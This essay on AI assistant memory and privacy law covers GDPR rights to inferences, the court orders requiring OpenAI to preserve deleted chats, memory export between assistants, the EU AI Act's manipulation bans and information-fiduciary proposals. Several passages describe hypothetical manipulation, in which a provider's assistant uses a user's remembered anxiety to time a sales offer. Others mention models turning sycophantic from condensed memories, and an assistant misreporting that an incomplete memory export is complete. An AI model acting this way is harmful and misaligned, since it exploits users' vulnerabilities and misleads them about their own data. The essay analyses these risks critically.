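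Her rights also depend on what kind of data she wants. Her rights to saved memories are relatively simple to work out. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) explain that an application typically keeps these memories in searchable storage, which may legally resemble any other database of personal information. Her rights to inferences are harder to work out. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) worked through the GDPR's wording right by right, with these results.

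| Right | What the user said or did | Inferences about the user | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Correction | Yes | No | No |
| Erasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Portability | Yes | Probably not | No |

The March chat belongs in the first column. A prediction that Ruth will accept offers made after 11 p.m. would be an inference. "User struggles with overspending" falls between the two because it is partly her own statement and partly the software's conclusion.

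One argument for letting her see such conclusions is that the GDPR's preamble lists diagnoses and doctors' assessments among the things patients may see, even though doctors produce them. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. It took a broader view in 2017, when it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data. Companies can also object that inferences reveal trade secrets, and Custers and Vrabec found that access depended largely on whether companies were willing to cooperate.

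A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), makes refusal harder. An automated credit assessment had prevented a woman from getting a mobile phone contract, and the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The case concerned an automated decision with serious consequences, so it doesn't settle what a company must reveal about a profile its assistant uses in conversation.

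Lawyers also disagree about correction. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system then concludes that the user is no longer allergic. They treat this as an inaccuracy covered by the GDPR's right to correction. Custers and Vrabec are more doubtful, because a company can call an inference statistically sound even when it is wrong about one person. The two views mostly concern different cases. A user can easily refute a false statement about her allergy, but Ruth could hardly disprove a prediction that she has a 75% chance of buying something at midnight.

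The GDPR lets people add a statement to incomplete data, though Custers and Vrabec doubt that companies would include such statements in their analyses. Including them should be technically easier for an assistant, because its model reads text. The software could place "Ruth says this was true only in March" beside the entry.

Erasure can fail in a different way, because software can infer deleted information again. Custers and Vrabec compare this to a town office deleting a record that a central database restores overnight. An assistant could likewise recreate the entry about overspending from any chat Ruth had missed.

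Regulators have begun to address memory, mainly in guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which warns that an agent may draw on its memory to process data about people unconnected to the task. *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the Spanish guidance calls for memory to be separated by purpose and user, with strict retention periods. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists related papers from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the British and Turkish regulators. The Spanish guidance addresses organisations that use agents to process personal data, so it only partly answers questions about a person's own long-running assistant.

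In the United States, people's rights depend largely on where they live. Loomba and Leong point out that California's main privacy law explicitly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. The law also includes a right to correction, but its right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which may exclude the business's own conclusions. In California, Ruth might therefore be able to see an inference but not make the company delete it.

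### When a court overrides deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request to preserve all the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete.

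OpenAI did not say that it would do this without a court order, so on 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including logs that a user or a privacy law required it to delete. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order affected Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, whose deleted chats would normally disappear from its systems within 30 days, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order also covered temporary chats.

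If Ruth had deleted her budget chat in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate system. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open this data, and only to meet legal obligations, so deletion should still have kept the chat out of ChatGPT's advice. But Ruth would have lost her own copy while the company kept one, which is the opposite of what she intended.

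OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever their users were.

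Chats that nobody had deleted were exposed too. The news organisations sought 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that these were randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to hand them over in anonymised form, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Two months later Wang ordered OpenAI to produce further sets of 78 million and 10 million logs after removing identifying details, the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported.

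The news organisations have since complained that OpenAI kept too little. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish it for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence", according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs. A provider can thus face demands to erase a chat and to preserve it at the same time. For Ruth, the safest chat is one the company never stored, and OpenAI says the order did not affect business customers whose agreements rule out storage.

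### Moving a memory to another assistant

The GDPR's right to portability lets people take data they have "provided" to a company and give it to a competitor. Custers and Vrabec think the right covers location data and similar records of what people do, but probably not inferences. Ruth could therefore take her chats but perhaps not the profile written from them. A new assistant could write a similar profile from the chats, which makes this limit less important.

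Some companies already offer tools for moving memories between assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, asking it to list everything it remembers, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The user pastes the reply into Claude, which saves the key information as new memory entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

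Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar prompt for Gemini, which also lets users upload complete chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude. As of April 2026, Google did not offer these imports in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where people have a legal right to portability. Moving between accounts with one provider can be harder than changing provider. Anthropic says users can't import exported data into another personal Claude account.

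A user who switches assistants by copying a list of memories loses a lot of information. The old assistant writes the list and may omit entries or get them wrong, even if it says the list is complete. The new assistant then condenses the list again. Unless the user also moves her chats, she loses the context that could show what an entry originally meant. Statistics about her behaviour, like the message ratings that Willison found in ChatGPT's profile of him, may stay with the old company.

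Portability makes it easier for Ruth to leave a provider, but exporting a memory doesn't delete the original. After the move, two companies may have a record of the anxiety she has forgotten, each with its own staff, security and legal disputes. The new company may also use her history for new purposes. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

Still, Ruth would lose much less time by leaving if she could take even half of her useful history with her. Dorri and Zwick expect portability and shared technical standards to make markets less likely to concentrate around the companies with the most memory.

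Ruth could get much of this benefit without copying her most intimate disclosures. Most of the ChatGPT memories that Garimella analysed held nothing more sensitive than a preference or a project, and these are often what a new assistant needs. Anthropic suggests editing the export prompt to exclude sensitive information, but Ruth would do better to export the whole list, read it, and remove what she doesn't want to share before pasting it into the new assistant. She might then come across the March remark, which the edited prompt would have hidden from her. She would still have to delete it from her old account.

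### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited two practices that could involve a remembered weakness:

- The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
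- The ban on exploitation covers AI systems that take advantage of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and so materially distort someone's behaviour.

Both bans apply whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, but the distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

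Ruth's habit of shopping when she is anxious would not automatically count as a vulnerability under the second ban. A lasting anxiety disorder might qualify as a disability, and serious debt as an economic situation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans accept over-indebtedness as a possible example, but exclude states that anyone may experience, such as loneliness. Ordinary anxiety seems closer to loneliness. The guidelines add that exploiting such states could still fall under the first ban, which has no list of vulnerabilities.

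The offer timed to Ruth's anxiety might count as a manipulative technique, but one $900 coat probably wouldn't cause significant harm. The Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so a year of such offers that left her unable to pay her rent would make a stronger case. So would a single loan offer aimed at a user whose assistant had recorded missed mortgage payments and a threat of foreclosure. The preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, which leaves plenty of room to argue over whether timing an ad is manipulative.

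US consumer law does not require a listed vulnerability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Forgetting helps meet the second condition, because Ruth can't easily avoid an influence based on something she doesn't know the company has. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury, though a small harm to many people can be enough. Only the FTC can enforce this rule, so Ruth could not sue under it. The FTC can also act against deception, such as a false promise to keep private chats away from advertisers.

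In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely and undermined parents' deletion requests. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Amazon sometimes kept written transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. The case relied partly on a children's privacy law, so adults could not count on the same protection.

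All these laws depend on someone noticing the violation, and a regulator would need the company's logs or a controlled test to learn that Ruth's March remark affected the offer.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would apply even to data that users have forgotten. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". The law requires fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, to act in the interests of people who depend on them. Balkin argued that online companies can be in a similar position because they know a great deal about their users and encourage their trust, while users cannot see what the companies do with that knowledge.

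The companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still make money from personal data, and Balkin expected less of them than of a doctor, but they could not betray users' trust by using the data against them. Ruth's provider could remember that she overspends when anxious and remind her of it, but could not use this knowledge to sell her a coat.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of a typical US company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit when the company acts against its users. They also thought doctors were a poor comparison for a company whose business depends on holding people's attention and targeting ads at them. They warned that a vague duty of loyalty might leave that business intact, make it look more respectable, and draw attention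 away from stronger measures such as competition law and limits on targeted advertising.

Balkin replied that directors must pursue profits within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. That seems a good answer to the argument about conflicting duties, but courts might still be unable to enforce a duty of loyalty against a company whose revenue depends on breaching it, or might interpret the duty so narrowly that little would change.

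An assistant fits Balkin's comparison better than a social network does, because it invites confidences and gives individual advice. A provider paid only by subscription would have less reason to exploit Ruth's anxiety than one that earned commission on coats, although it would still want her to renew. Loyalty and limits on the business model could therefore work together, because a company that earns nothing from the coat is easier to hold to a promise not to push it.

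Even a perfectly loyal provider would still remember more than Ruth does. In republican terms, an enforceable duty of loyalty would reduce the provider's power over her by making interference punishable. The duty would do little if nobody checked the provider's compliance, since Ruth cannot detect a breach herself.

### Six principles for designing memory

Dorri and Zwick propose six principles for reducing memory power asymmetry. Companies and lawmakers have tried parts of most of them.

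| Principle | What it could involve | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Align memory with the user's goals | Asking whether to keep an episode; checking later that the goals still hold | Claude needs the user's permission to save sensitive topics |
| Make memory transparent and open to challenge | Showing what is stored and why it came up; letting users dispute it | Memory summaries and ChatGPT's list of sources, both of which can be incomplete |
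| Build in forgetting | Expiry dates, fading, resets, fresh consent before risky uses of old data | Automatic deletion of Gemini activity; memory resets in Claude |
| Support human memory instead of replacing it | Showing past decisions in context, with more than one interpretation | Links to past chats in ChatGPT's sources come closest |
| Keep contexts apart | Separate stores for areas such as health and money | Separate memories for Claude projects |
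| Establish outside oversight | Limits on retention, rights to erasure and portability, independent audits | GDPR rights; audits by outside researchers |

The gap narrows when the company forgets some of what it knows about the user. Showing users what the company remembers and supporting their own memory can also narrow it. Keeping contexts apart makes it harder for the company to combine what it knows, but the company still has all of it. Separating contexts also wouldn't keep Ruth's March remark out of the advice about the coat, because both concern money.

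One version of forgetting that Dorri and Zwick suggest would gradually compress old conversations into abstract summaries. That resembles human memory, but the assistant could keep "struggles with overspending" after losing the chat Ruth needed to challenge it. In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, condensed entries also made models more sycophantic than full chats did. Deleting the summary along with the chat, or before it, would avoid leaving Ruth with a summary she can't check, but would also lose anything useful in either.

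Dorri and Zwick also predict that transparency will make people trust an AI more and see it as fairer, even if the underlying asymmetry remains large. If they are right, a company could earn more trust with a well-designed memory page while still knowing far more of the shared history than its users do, and those users might then confide more. It would be better to judge the page by whether people who had read it still knew, some months later, what the assistant had stored than by how much their trust had risen.

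Most of the predictions about these principles' effects are untested. To test the predictions about forgetting, Dorri and Zwick suggest comparing an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years. The trial would have to run for many months, because the two assistants would remember the same things for the first 30 days.
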